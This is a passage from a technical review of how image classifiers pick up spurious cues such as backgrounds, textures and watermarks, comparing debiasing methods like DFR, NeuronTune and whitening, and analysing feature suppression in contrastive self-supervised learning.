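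Refitting also works less well on some other benchmarks. Rammohan and colleagues tested it on a hard version of Spawrious, which pairs dog breeds with locations. Worst-group accuracy was only 49.9% with the smallest DINOv2 encoder, compared with 73.9% with the largest, so the encoder was a large part of the problem here. When they gave the smallest encoder crops around the main object instead of whole images, the same refitting reached 64.6%. Its whole-image representation evidently did not separate the breeds well enough for a linear layer to recover them.

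The method fails for a different reason when the training data contain no exceptions. In a cats-and-dogs benchmark from the MetaShift collection, every training cat is indoors and every training dog outdoors, while the test images reverse this. The benchmark has no validation set, so Rammohan and colleagues drew the balanced samples from the training images. Two of the four groups are empty there, so balancing only equalises the number of cats and dogs. DFR did slightly worse than an ordinary linear probe at all four encoder sizes, for example 54.5% against 56.0% with the smallest. This result is weak evidence about what the encoders represent, because a probe cannot learn to ignore a cue that always matches the label in its training data.

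### Methods that need no group labels

NeuronTune also refits the last layer, but it looks for misleading parts of the representation without knowing the groups. It starts from a network with ordinary training and runs it on the validation images, which have class labels but no group labels. For each number i in the representation and each class y, it computes a score:

δ = median of |z_i| over misclassified images of class y − median of |z_i| over correctly classified images of class y

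Suppose one number in the representation is larger when an image contains trees. Among waterbirds, it is large mainly for those on land, which the network tends to misclassify. If its median is 1.5 for the misclassified waterbirds and 0.3 for the others, its score for the waterbird class is the difference, 1.2. NeuronTune sets a number to zero for all images if its score is positive for any class. It then refits the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each class, and repeats the procedure. It selects the resulting model whose scores have the largest sum of absolute values.

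Zheng and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA when they refit the last layer on the training images. When they used half of the validation set to find the misleading numbers and the other half to refit, accuracy rose to 92.5% and 87.3%, about the same as DFR's.

In their control experiment, refitting on the training images with balanced classes, but without setting anything to zero, gave 82.7% on Waterbirds and 53.9% on CelebA. So balancing the classes accounts for about half of the improvement over ordinary training on Waterbirds, while on CelebA most of it comes from zeroing the misleading numbers. The removal has to be complete. On CelebA, multiplying these numbers by 0.2 instead of 0 gave 71.5%, no better than the 73.0% without any suppression. This makes sense, because a linear layer can cancel a factor of 0.2 by making the weight five times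 larger.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that their method brings a model closer to an unbiased one. The proof covers a simplified linear model, in which refitting corrects only the weight on the core component and leaves the weight on the spurious component unchanged. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof. Besides the two usual benchmarks, they include a test on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers. NeuronTune raised a smaller network's accuracy there from 24.9% to 37.3%, while LfF had no effect.

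Whitening is simpler still. It removes the advantage that high-variance directions have in a linear probe. Holstege and colleagues subtract the average representation, rotate the rest into uncorrelated directions, and divide each direction by its standard deviation √λ. Then they fit an ordinary probe with balanced class weights. They need no group labels, even for tuning, because they choose the penalty strength by validation accuracy averaged over the classes.

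The simulation from the first section shows how much this can change. Let σ be the spread of each feature around its two typical values, and let ρ be the correlation between cue and label. With more noise features than images, and many of both, the parts of the margin that come from the core and spurious features approach

core: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²), spurious: ρσ²/(ζ² − ρ²), with ζ = 1 + σ²

In the simulation, σ was 0.1 and the cue agreed with the label 90% of the time, so ρ = 0.8. The core feature supplied 0.97 of the margin and the shortcut 0.02. In the simplified calculation without whitening, the corresponding figures were 0.10 and 0.62. The formulas do not include the scale of the shortcut.

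On Waterbirds, whitening the representation of a ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. It also beat standardisation, which gives each number in the representation unit variance but leaves the numbers correlated, by 23.6 points. Accuracy averaged over the four groups also improved, so the gain did not come at the other groups' expense. Whitening improved results on CelebA too. It gave similar gains with an encoder from DINO, the self-supervised method that preceded DINOv2, although with that encoder standardisation did equally well on CelebA. Holstege and colleagues had retrained the DINO encoder on the benchmarks' human labels, so its results do not test learning without labels.

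Adding whitening to DFR helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. On a text benchmark where the cue is a negation word, whitening alone had no clear effect. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation is not a simple feature and may partly define the label. Their method relies on high-variance directions being the misleading ones, so it would do harm where the core feature varies most. Whitening can also magnify directions that are almost entirely noise, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the estimated variances before dividing by them.

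### How much depends on group labels

The next table compares the main methods on ResNet-50. The figures for LfF and group DRO come from Rammohan and colleagues, who took them from earlier work. The rest come from Zheng and colleagues. BAM, from 2024, is similar to JTT but amplifies the first network's bias before collecting its errors.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
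|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | no | 97.3% | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| LfF | no | yes | 91.2% | 78.0% | – |
| JTT | no | yes | 93.3% | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | yes | yes | 93.5% | 91.4% | – |
| DFR | no | yes, also to fit the last layer | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.0% |
| BAM | no | yes | 91.4% | 89.2% | 83.5% |
| BAM | no | no | 91.4% | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| NeuronTune | no | no | 94.4% | 92.2% | 83.1% |
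| NeuronTune, refitted on validation images | no | no | 94.5% | 92.5% | 87.3% |

The two rows for BAM are the most direct evidence on model selection, since they differ only in the use of group labels. Selecting the model without them lowered the score by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and by 3.4 on CelebA, where repeated runs varied by about as much. NeuronTune's results show a similar pattern. Without group labels, methods can now achieve nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training on Waterbirds and most of it on CelebA. This may not hold for the older methods. Zheng and colleagues report that another method, which refits the last layer on reweighted images, fell further behind NeuronTune when they selected its models without group labels.

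However, NeuronTune needs images that the network has not trained on. When Zheng and colleagues used the training images to look for misleading numbers, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and 58.5% on CelebA. They say the network may have memorised patterns in those images. On Waterbirds, the drop is probably also due to a difference between the training and validation sets. In the original release, the validation set shows each kind of bird on land and on water equally often, so it contains a much larger share of exceptions than the training set. Its designers needed to know the groups to balance it this way, so a method that uses this set benefits from that knowledge even if it never reads a group label. Holstege and colleagues' copy provides a stricter test because its validation set is as biased as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 images.

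Group labels can also influence a method's design. Zheng and colleagues say their experiments showed that their selection score picks robust models, but those experiments had to compare the score with worst-group accuracy. Holstege and colleagues used a slightly different version of NeuronTune and got better results by selecting on accuracy averaged over the classes.

Small differences in the table mean little because results for the same method vary widely between studies. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 78.6% to 91.6% in the papers discussed here. Much more elaborate methods also reach similar accuracy. Yadav and colleagues used an image generator to create four new backgrounds around each training bird. They then trained the encoder contrastively to give the same bird similar representations on different backgrounds, and finished with group DRO. This reached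 92.5%, or 89.6% without the contrastive stage. Although the method used group labels throughout, it only equalled NeuronTune.

### Frozen DINOv2 encoders

A better encoder can matter more than the choice of debiasing method. Rammohan and colleagues fitted linear probes to four sizes of DINOv2, which learned from about 142 million images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the encoder processes the whole image, first with an ordinary linear probe and then with DFR's balanced refitting:

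| Weights in the encoder | Ordinary probe | Balanced refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 72.7% | 90.4% |
| 86 million | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| 300 million | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| 1.1 billion | 92.8% | 96.4% |

With an ordinary probe, the smallest encoder does no better on the worst group than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Without debiasing, the largest encoder matches the best debiasing methods. Refitting the probe on balanced data raises the smallest encoder's accuracy by almost 18 points, so most of its errors come from the biased data used to fit the original probe.

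When Rammohan and colleagues kept only the central 128 × 128 pixels of each 224 × 224 image, worst-group accuracy rose to 78.7% for the smallest encoder and 94.9% for the largest. With crops at random positions, it fell to 32.4% for the smallest, below the 50% expected from guessing. A small random crop often misses the bird and leaves the probe with only the background, which in the worst group indicates the wrong class. For the largest encoder, a single random crop covering 8% of the image gave 47.4%, compared with 86.3% for a central crop of the same size.

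Centre crops work because the birds in Waterbirds are mostly in the middle of the picture. Photographers tend to frame their subjects this way, which Torralba and Efros listed as a source of dataset bias. A centre crop removes much of the misleading background and keeps the bird without having to recognise it. The benchmark's centre bias therefore helps models avoid its background bias.

To measure this bias, Rammohan and colleagues sorted the 5,794 test images by the bird's distance from the centre. For the smallest encoder with centre crops, worst-group accuracy was 84.5% on the 10% of images with the most central birds and 78.4% on the 10% with the least central. For the most and least central 1%, it was 86.7% and 63.6%, but these last figures are rough because each set has only 58 images, with fewer than 20 in its smallest group.

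The same bias can inflate a debiasing method's score. iFAM, which learns during training which parts of an image to keep, reached 96.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds. It scored 100% on the 58 most central birds and 81.8% on the 58 least central, so it may have partly learned to keep the middle of the image. Rammohan and colleagues' own method chooses crops by attention, the weights that an encoder of this type gives to different patches of the image. Using the attention of the smallest DINOv2 to place two crops and the largest DINOv2 to represent them, the method reached 95.3% without group labels. When the smallest encoder did both steps, accuracy also fell for birds far from the centre, but less steeply than iFAM's.

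They also compared attention in a small DINO encoder, trained without human labels, and DeiT, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same ImageNet photographs with labels. On Waterbirds, DINO put 68.9% of its attention inside the box around the bird, and DeiT put 39.4%. The point of highest attention was inside the box in 93.9% of images for DINO and 15.7% for DeiT.

This suggests that self-supervised training can direct an encoder towards the main object better than labels do. But attention does not reliably predict worst-group accuracy. The largest DINOv2 put only 60.8% of its attention on the bird, compared with 82.0% for the smallest, yet the largest model's probe did far better on whole images. Rammohan and colleagues did not report worst-group accuracy for DINO and DeiT, so it is unclear whether the difference in attention between those two would lead to fewer errors.

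Good results on Waterbirds also do not carry over to every shortcut. On CelebA, an ordinary probe on the smallest DINOv2 classified 94.2% of images correctly on average but only 31.1% of those of blond men, fewer than a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Attention-based crops lowered this to 23.3%, because the encoder attended to the face or the lower body instead of the hair. Training a small add-on to redirect the attention raised accuracy on blond men to 66.1%. Focusing on the main object helps when the shortcut is in the background, but in CelebA the hair and the cues to gender belong to the same person.

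All these experiments with frozen encoders test transfer, meaning how well features learned from other data serve a new task. Only the probe learned from Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training images. DINOv2 learned from other images, and nobody measured here how strongly birds and backgrounds were correlated in them. The results therefore cannot show whether an encoder that trains on biased images without labels picks up their bias.

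## ImageNet: texture, background and watermark cues

Researchers have trained many encoders on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, some with the human labels and some without, so ImageNet allows the comparison that the frozen DINOv2 encoders did not. Nobody planted its shortcuts, so researchers look for them by altering the test images. They have mostly studied three cues: the texture of an object's surface, the background, and a watermark found on many pictures of cardboard boxes.

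### Texture against shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which texture and shape indicate different objects. CNNs, or convolutional networks, are the type that ResNet-50 belongs to. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories, they made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images. Their measure ignores answers that match neither cue:

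shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet's labels scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%.

Texture is a useful cue on ImageNet. A network that could only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show most outlines, included the right category in its top five predictions for 70.0% of images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. When ResNet-50 was trained on these images, its shape bias rose to 81%, which shows that the architecture can learn to use shape.

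In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that the original networks preferred texture. They point out that style transfer also copies colours and small contours, and spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Their own test weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. To disrupt an object's overall shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also breaks up its parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakens texture, and conversion to greyscale removes colour. The table shows the share of accuracy that remained:

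| | Overall shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, the 6 × 6 shuffle was a stronger alteration than the smoothing filter. By their measures, the shuffle left 18% of the shape information in an image, while the filter left 52% of the texture information, so some of ResNet-50's larger loss after shuffling may reflect this difference. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which could themselves mislead a network.

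The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A network may classify a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant, yet still need intact ears and legs to recognise an ordinary cat. Cue-conflict images show which cue a network follows when two disagree, while suppression shows how much it relies on each cue in normal photographs, to the extent that the alterations affect only the intended cue.

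Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that many cue-conflict images are hard to recognise as either object. When convolutional networks could answer with any ImageNet category, they named the shape in only 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. Shape bias does not reveal such low scores because it depends only on the ratio of shape to texture answers, which is the same for 8% and 2% as for 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues instead test shape and texture in separate images, where the average scores were 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

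### Texture without labels

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared ways of training the same ResNet-50 encoder. They then froze each encoder, fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labels, and tested it on the cue-conflict images:

| How the encoder learned | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
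| Human labels | 13.5% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Predicting an image's rotation | 14.2% | 29.8% | 32.3% |
| Matching altered copies of an image (Exemplar) | 7.5% | 44.7% | 14.4% |
| Learning alongside an image generator (BigBiGAN) | 17.7% | 37.7% | 31.9% |
| Contrastive learning (SimCLR) | 17.3% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
| Human labels with SimCLR's augmentations | 23.1% | 34.0% | 40.4% |

SimCLR's shape bias is 15 points higher than that of the network with ordinary labelled training. But a network trained with labels and the same augmentations as SimCLR has a slightly higher shape bias than SimCLR (last row), so the augmentations probably explain the improvement.

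The separate columns also support the objection to ratios. The rotation method recognised shapes only slightly more often than the labelled network, and its shape bias was higher almost entirely because it recognised fewer textures. If SimCLR had given as many texture answers as the labelled network, its shape bias would have been only 26%.

An encoder with a low shape bias can still retain information about shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also used the cue-conflict images to train linear classifiers on the final convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained with labels. These classifiers identified the shape in 66.2% of new images and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

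*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight contrastive networks with 24 supervised ones. Most of the contrastive networks had a strong texture bias, as supervised networks do. The three versions of SimCLR were less biased, with 58.3% to 61.2% of their decisions following texture, but the supervised Inception-V3 was within that range at 60.7%. SimCLR was also more robust to some kinds of noise and to low contrast. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the training task or from the augmentations.

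They also checked whether the networks made mistakes on the same images. Their measure was

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of images should agree on 68% by chance, so if they agree on 84%, κ is 0.5. On cue-conflict images, outlines and silhouettes, a labelled and an unlabelled network shared errors as consistently as two labelled networks did. Both kinds shared far fewer errors with people. Removing the labels had apparently changed the networks' strategies very little, although all the networks were convolutional and every unlabelled encoder received a final layer fitted to ImageNet's labels.

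The newer suppression test adds little on this question, because all 12 networks in Burgert and colleagues' main comparison used labels or captions in training. The closest to label-free is ConvNeXt V2, which learned to fill in missing parts of images before its labelled training. It kept 65% of its accuracy when the parts of objects were disrupted, compared with 61% for the original ConvNeXt, but the two networks also differ in design.

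### Swapping the background

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measures reliance on backgrounds with ImageNet-9, a dataset that groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles. The researchers cut the objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. One version takes each new background from an image of the same class, and another takes it from a random class. Both versions contain the flaws of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, called the background gap, mostly reflects the information in the background.

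| ResNet-50 trained on | Background from same class | Background from random class | Gap | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points | 17.8% |
| Images of the nine classes | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points | 43.6% |

For the last column, Xiao and colleagues covered the object's whole bounding box with pieces of the surrounding background. Guessing would give 11.1% accuracy. The network trained on the nine classes relied on backgrounds much more, and the reason is unclear. They suspected its coarser labels or smaller training set, but a preliminary experiment supported neither explanation.

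Testing with random backgrounds underestimates how badly a model can fail. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network classify the image as the background's class. When they trained a network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell. This drop is to be expected, because the background of an ordinary photograph is often informative.

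Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the two kinds of background with a graded scale. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights u for each category, and they define the distance between categories i and j as

1 − uᵢ·uⱼ / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖)

They combined this distance across ten networks and pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly distant categories. The accuracy of all 35 models they tested fell by roughly 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest backgrounds. A minority of backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, had the opposite effect.

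One network misclassified many images even though numerous patches, taken separately, pointed to the right object. Using that evidence to re-rank the network's answers raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, on the same images the researchers had used to develop the method. So part of the background problem lies in how the network combines information it already has. The researchers used features from DINO, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder to check the distance scale and did not test them as classifiers.

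Indirect evidence suggests that training without labels makes encoders more dependent on backgrounds. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) removed or replaced the backgrounds in some training images for three methods: MoCo-v2, which is contrastive; BYOL, which matches two versions of an image without pushing others away; and SwAV, which predicts cluster assignments. Linear-probe accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 67.7% to 69.5% for MoCo-v2, from 72.7% to 73.9% for BYOL, and from 72.2% to 73.6% for SwAV, but the background changes did not help training with labels.

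One plausible reason is that two crops of the same photograph usually share a background, which helps an encoder match them. SwAV gained about as much as the other methods, so clustering gave no obvious protection against this. But accuracy on ordinary images does not measure how much a network relies on backgrounds. A network trained with labels may also rely on them, but lose as much useful information as it gains when they change.

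### The watermark on the cartons

Many training images in ImageNet's "carton" category have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, noticed that ResNet-50 focused on this area when it predicted "carton". None of the carton images in the validation set has the watermark, and the network recognised 48% of them, compared with 76% of validation images overall.

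ImageNet-W tests the watermark shortcut by adding a transparent watermark to every ImageNet validation image. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on the carton images. The average drop across the models tested was 10.7 points. The characters in the added watermark differed from those in the training images, so the presence of a watermark seems to matter more than its wording.

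The average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, which is probably too small an increase to explain the whole drop in accuracy. The watermark may also lower accuracy by covering part of the object. The gain on carton images is a more specific measure of the shortcut, but it is rough because the category has only 50 validation images, so each one counts for two percentage points.

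Li and colleagues ran the same tests on self-supervised encoders. The next table also has columns for texture (points lost on the repainted version of ImageNet) and background (the gap on ImageNet-9). ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

| Network and training | Ordinary accuracy | Lost with watermark | Gained on cartons | Lost with texture changed | Background gap |
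|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 20.7 | 44 | – | – |
| ViT-B/16, labels | 81.1% | 6.7 | 26 | 62.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT-B/16, MoCo v3 | 76.7% | 16.0 | 22 | 63.4 | 7.8 |
| ViT-B/16, masked autoencoder, then labels | 83.7% | 4.6 | 24 | 65.2 | 4.5 |

MoCo v3 is a contrastive method, tested here with a linear probe. With ResNet-50, it lost less accuracy to the watermark than the labelled network did, but with ViT-B/16 it lost more than twice as much. The gains on carton images differ by only two images in each pair. These results do not consistently show whether labels strengthen the watermark shortcut. The background gap is wider for MoCo v3, which agrees with the indirect evidence above, but this comparison covers only one pair of networks.

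MoCo v3 was trained without labels, so the link between the watermark and the "carton" category formed when the probe was trained. Li and colleagues found the shortcut even in versions of CLIP that were not trained on ImageNet's labels. Adding the watermark to carton images raised the accuracy of these versions by 12 to 16 points. The shortcut probably comes from the captioned web images used to train CLIP, because such collections also contain cartons with watermarks.

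The masked autoencoder is a poor test of learning without labels because its whole network was later trained with labels. Such training can quickly change which cues a network uses. Park and colleagues laid textures over photographs and first trained networks on images whose textures were uninformative. These networks correctly classified 30.5% of images whose texture conflicted with the object. After one pass through data in which the texture always matched the object, their accuracy on the conflicting images fell to 4.7%.

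Both networks ended at about 18.5% accuracy on the repainted images. In the texture column, the masked autoencoder lost 65.2 points and the labelled network 62.6 because the masked autoencoder started from a higher accuracy, so its larger drop may not mean that it depends more on texture.

### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one shortcut by design, but real photographs contain several at once. Li and colleagues therefore built UrbanCars, in which a classifier has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car on an urban or rural background, with a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the second object each independently match the type of car in 95% of training images.

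With ordinary training, the network was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix of backgrounds and second objects as the training set. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was unusual and 11.2 points lower when only the second object was. When both were unusual, it fell by 69.2 points, far more than the sum of the separate losses. Changing one cue at a time can therefore understate the network's reliance on it, because the network can still use the other cue to get the right answer.

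Removing one shortcut often made the network rely more on the other. With group labels for backgrounds alone, group DRO cut the accuracy drop from unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the drop from unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the second object alone, the drop from unusual objects almost disappeared, but the drop from unusual backgrounds doubled to 31.4 points. This makes sense, since a network that can no longer use one cue still has another that is right 95% of the time.

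Just Train Twice, which doesn't use group labels, had the same problem. Its first network learns the background earlier than the second object, so the mistakes the method collects from that network depend on when its training stops. When the first network trained for one pass through the data, the method reduced reliance on the background and slightly increased reliance on the object. After two passes, the pattern reversed.

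The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Refitting ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures reduced the accuracy drop on repainted images from 69.4 to 64.0 points. The background gap grew from 5.2 to 5.7 points, and the gain on watermarked cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, but that last change amounts to three images.

Li and colleagues' remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. A small classifier estimates which kind a new image resembles and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were unusual from 69.2 to 5.9 points. The method does not need group labels, but it does require knowing which shortcuts to expect.

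### Images chosen by category

Even the encoders trained without labels learned from photographs that ImageNet's makers had collected to illustrate a list of objects. In these photographs, watermarks tend to appear with boxes, whether or not training uses the label "carton". For nearly all of these encoders, researchers then trained the final classifier on ImageNet's labels.

The tests therefore cover encoders trained without labels but on images that people selected. Under those conditions, all three shortcuts remain. For texture, the choice of augmentations matters more than whether labels are used. The few comparisons for backgrounds tend to show greater reliance on them without labels, and those for the watermark give mixed results.

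SEER, another encoder that Li and colleagues tested, comes closer to removing the selection of images as well. It first learned without labels from a billion Instagram images, then trained on ImageNet's labels. The watermark lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 14.1 for a network of the same design trained only on ImageNet with labels. Its background gap was slightly wider, at 7.1 points compared with 6.4. Because SEER saw several hundred times as many images, the comparison cannot separate the effects of selection and quantity.

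## Contrastive learning: how crops and colour changes select features

Training without human labels still requires a task, and the task can have its own shortcuts. Early self-supervised methods used hand-made puzzles called pretext tasks. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros cut two neighbouring patches out of a photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch had relative to the first. They expected this pretext task to require some knowledge of objects, for example that a cat's ears are above its eyes.

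Lines and textures that continue from one patch into the next also reveal the patches' relative position, so the researchers left a gap between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to 7 pixels. The network still used a cue from the camera lens that they had not foreseen. Some lenses make the green part of an image slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, which leaves coloured fringes that change with distance from the centre. A network that detects these fringes can work out where each patch was in the photograph, and therefore how the patches were positioned relative to each other.

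To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict the location of a single patch. For the 10% of images on which it did best, the average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images overstates the network's accuracy, but the error rose to 0.321 when the researchers shifted green and magenta towards grey, so the network was using the colour fringes. For the original puzzle, they used either this colour shift or a cruder fix, replacing two of the three colour channels with noise. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) instead blurs the colours and leaves the brightness sharp, which preserves more of the colour information.

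All these fixes require someone to notice the shortcut first. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) describes a more general method, which puts a small network, called a lens, in front of the encoder. The lens is trained to make the pretext task harder, while a penalty keeps the altered image close to the original. It therefore tends to remove cues that take up little of the image but help a lot with the task. In tests with artificial shortcuts, the lens raised accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8% when the shortcut was an arrow, and from 19.3% to 73.5% when it was a shift between the colour channels. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022) notes that the lens can paint over local cues such as logos. The lens would probably do less about a bird's background, because replacing a background changes most of the image.

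### When one cue is enough

In contrastive learning, the task is to match two augmented views of one image among views of other images. The loss for one image is

−log [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the representations of the two matching views, and sᵢ is the similarity to the i-th other image. Similarity is at most 1. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar of the other images contribute to the sum, and they dominate it when τ is small.

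Suppose an encoder represents only one cue, such as the dominant colour, and compares each image with 1,000 others. If the cue has 10 equally common values, about 100 of the others get the same representation as the image, and the loss is roughly log(1 + 100) = 4.6. Learning another feature would reduce it a lot. If the cue has a million values, almost none of the others share the image's value. The loss is then already close to zero, so learning shapes or objects would reduce it very little.

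Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied feature suppression, in which features that are easy to match keep a model from learning others. For example, two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a model can match them by colour alone. SimCLR therefore also changes the colours at random, and its representations are much worse without those changes. However, augmentations only remove cues that their designers thought of.

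In one experiment, the researchers placed two handwritten digits on a canvas. They kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. The table shows how often a linear probe recognised the small digit:

| Size of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 50 × 50 | 99.2% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| 60 × 60 | 99.1% | 24.9% | 88.5% |
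| 80 × 80 | 99.0% | 20.3% | 39.9% |

An untrained encoder scored about 16.5%, so at τ = 0.2 SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit once the other digit was large enough. It recognised the large digit almost perfectly throughout. SimCLR still reached about 99% after training on canvases with eight digits of equal size, so the presence of several objects was not in itself the problem. The comparison with labels is a bit unfair, since the labels presumably named both digits and so rewarded the network for learning both.

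Chen and colleagues also added channels to each image that encoded a random number, which was the same in both views. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to make the encoder ignore the picture completely. Other contrastive losses and larger batches did not prevent this. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible values, so the batch would have to double too, and 30 bits would require a batch of more than a billion images. A variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and rebuild them, lost much less accuracy. BYOL had the same problem as SimCLR in a preliminary test. Chen and colleagues expected clustering methods to have it too, but they did not test them.

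### Harder comparisons

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it ignores (suppresses) a given feature or separates all of that feature's values. The proof assumes that each image is compared with infinitely many others and that each feature varies as richly as the representation itself. Longer training therefore does not guarantee that an encoder will avoid suppressing features.

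The main test used artificial images covering every combination of 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 textures. Across 33 SimCLR encoders, those with lower contrastive loss tended to recognise colour better but shape and texture worse. The researchers switched off SimCLR's colour changes for this test, so the result applies to training in which the augmentations leave an easy cue in place.

Lowering the temperature, or choosing other images that resemble the first one, made the task harder. The encoder then represented shape and texture better but colour worse. Robinson and colleagues also proved that in the extreme case, where all the images in a comparison share a feature, the best encoder ignores that feature. This suggests a way to remedy a known bias, such as comparing birds on water only with other birds on water, but it requires a background label for every image.

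Their own method needs no such labels. It subtracts a small number ε from s₊, adds ε to every sᵢ, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, each of the other images counts about 1.5 times as much relative to the matching view, so the features the encoder already uses are no longer enough. On the artificial images, the method improved recognition of colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. The benefit on photographs was small. On 100 ImageNet categories, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.1%.

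Adding an image reconstruction task also reduces suppression. However, *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes this as too computationally demanding for models as large as CLIP, and Robinson and colleagues point out that it has harmed the representation of some features.

### Augmentations as links between groups

The competing features in these experiments are unrelated to each other, whereas *Views Can Be Deceiving* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed spurious correlations such as the one in Waterbirds. A crop of a waterbird picture may show little except water, so it could equally have come from a picture of a landbird on water. Augmentations thus link groups, and contrastive learning pulls the representations of linked groups together.

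Suppose that the four groups are equally common and that, for two views of one image, the links have these weights:

- 0.70 when both views look like the same group
- 0.20 when they share the background but not the type of bird
- 0.06 when they share the type of bird but not the background
- 0.04 when they share neither

The weights form a 4 × 4 table A. Hamidieh and colleagues use a version of the contrastive loss that is easier to analyse, in which training minimises ‖A − FFᵀ‖² and each row of F is the representation of one group. The best F consists of the eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector here is a pattern of plus and minus signs over the groups. To get its eigenvalue, add the weights of links between groups with equal signs and subtract the rest:

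- no distinction between groups: 0.70 + 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 1
- background: 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.80
- type of bird: 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.52
- whether bird and background match: 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.48

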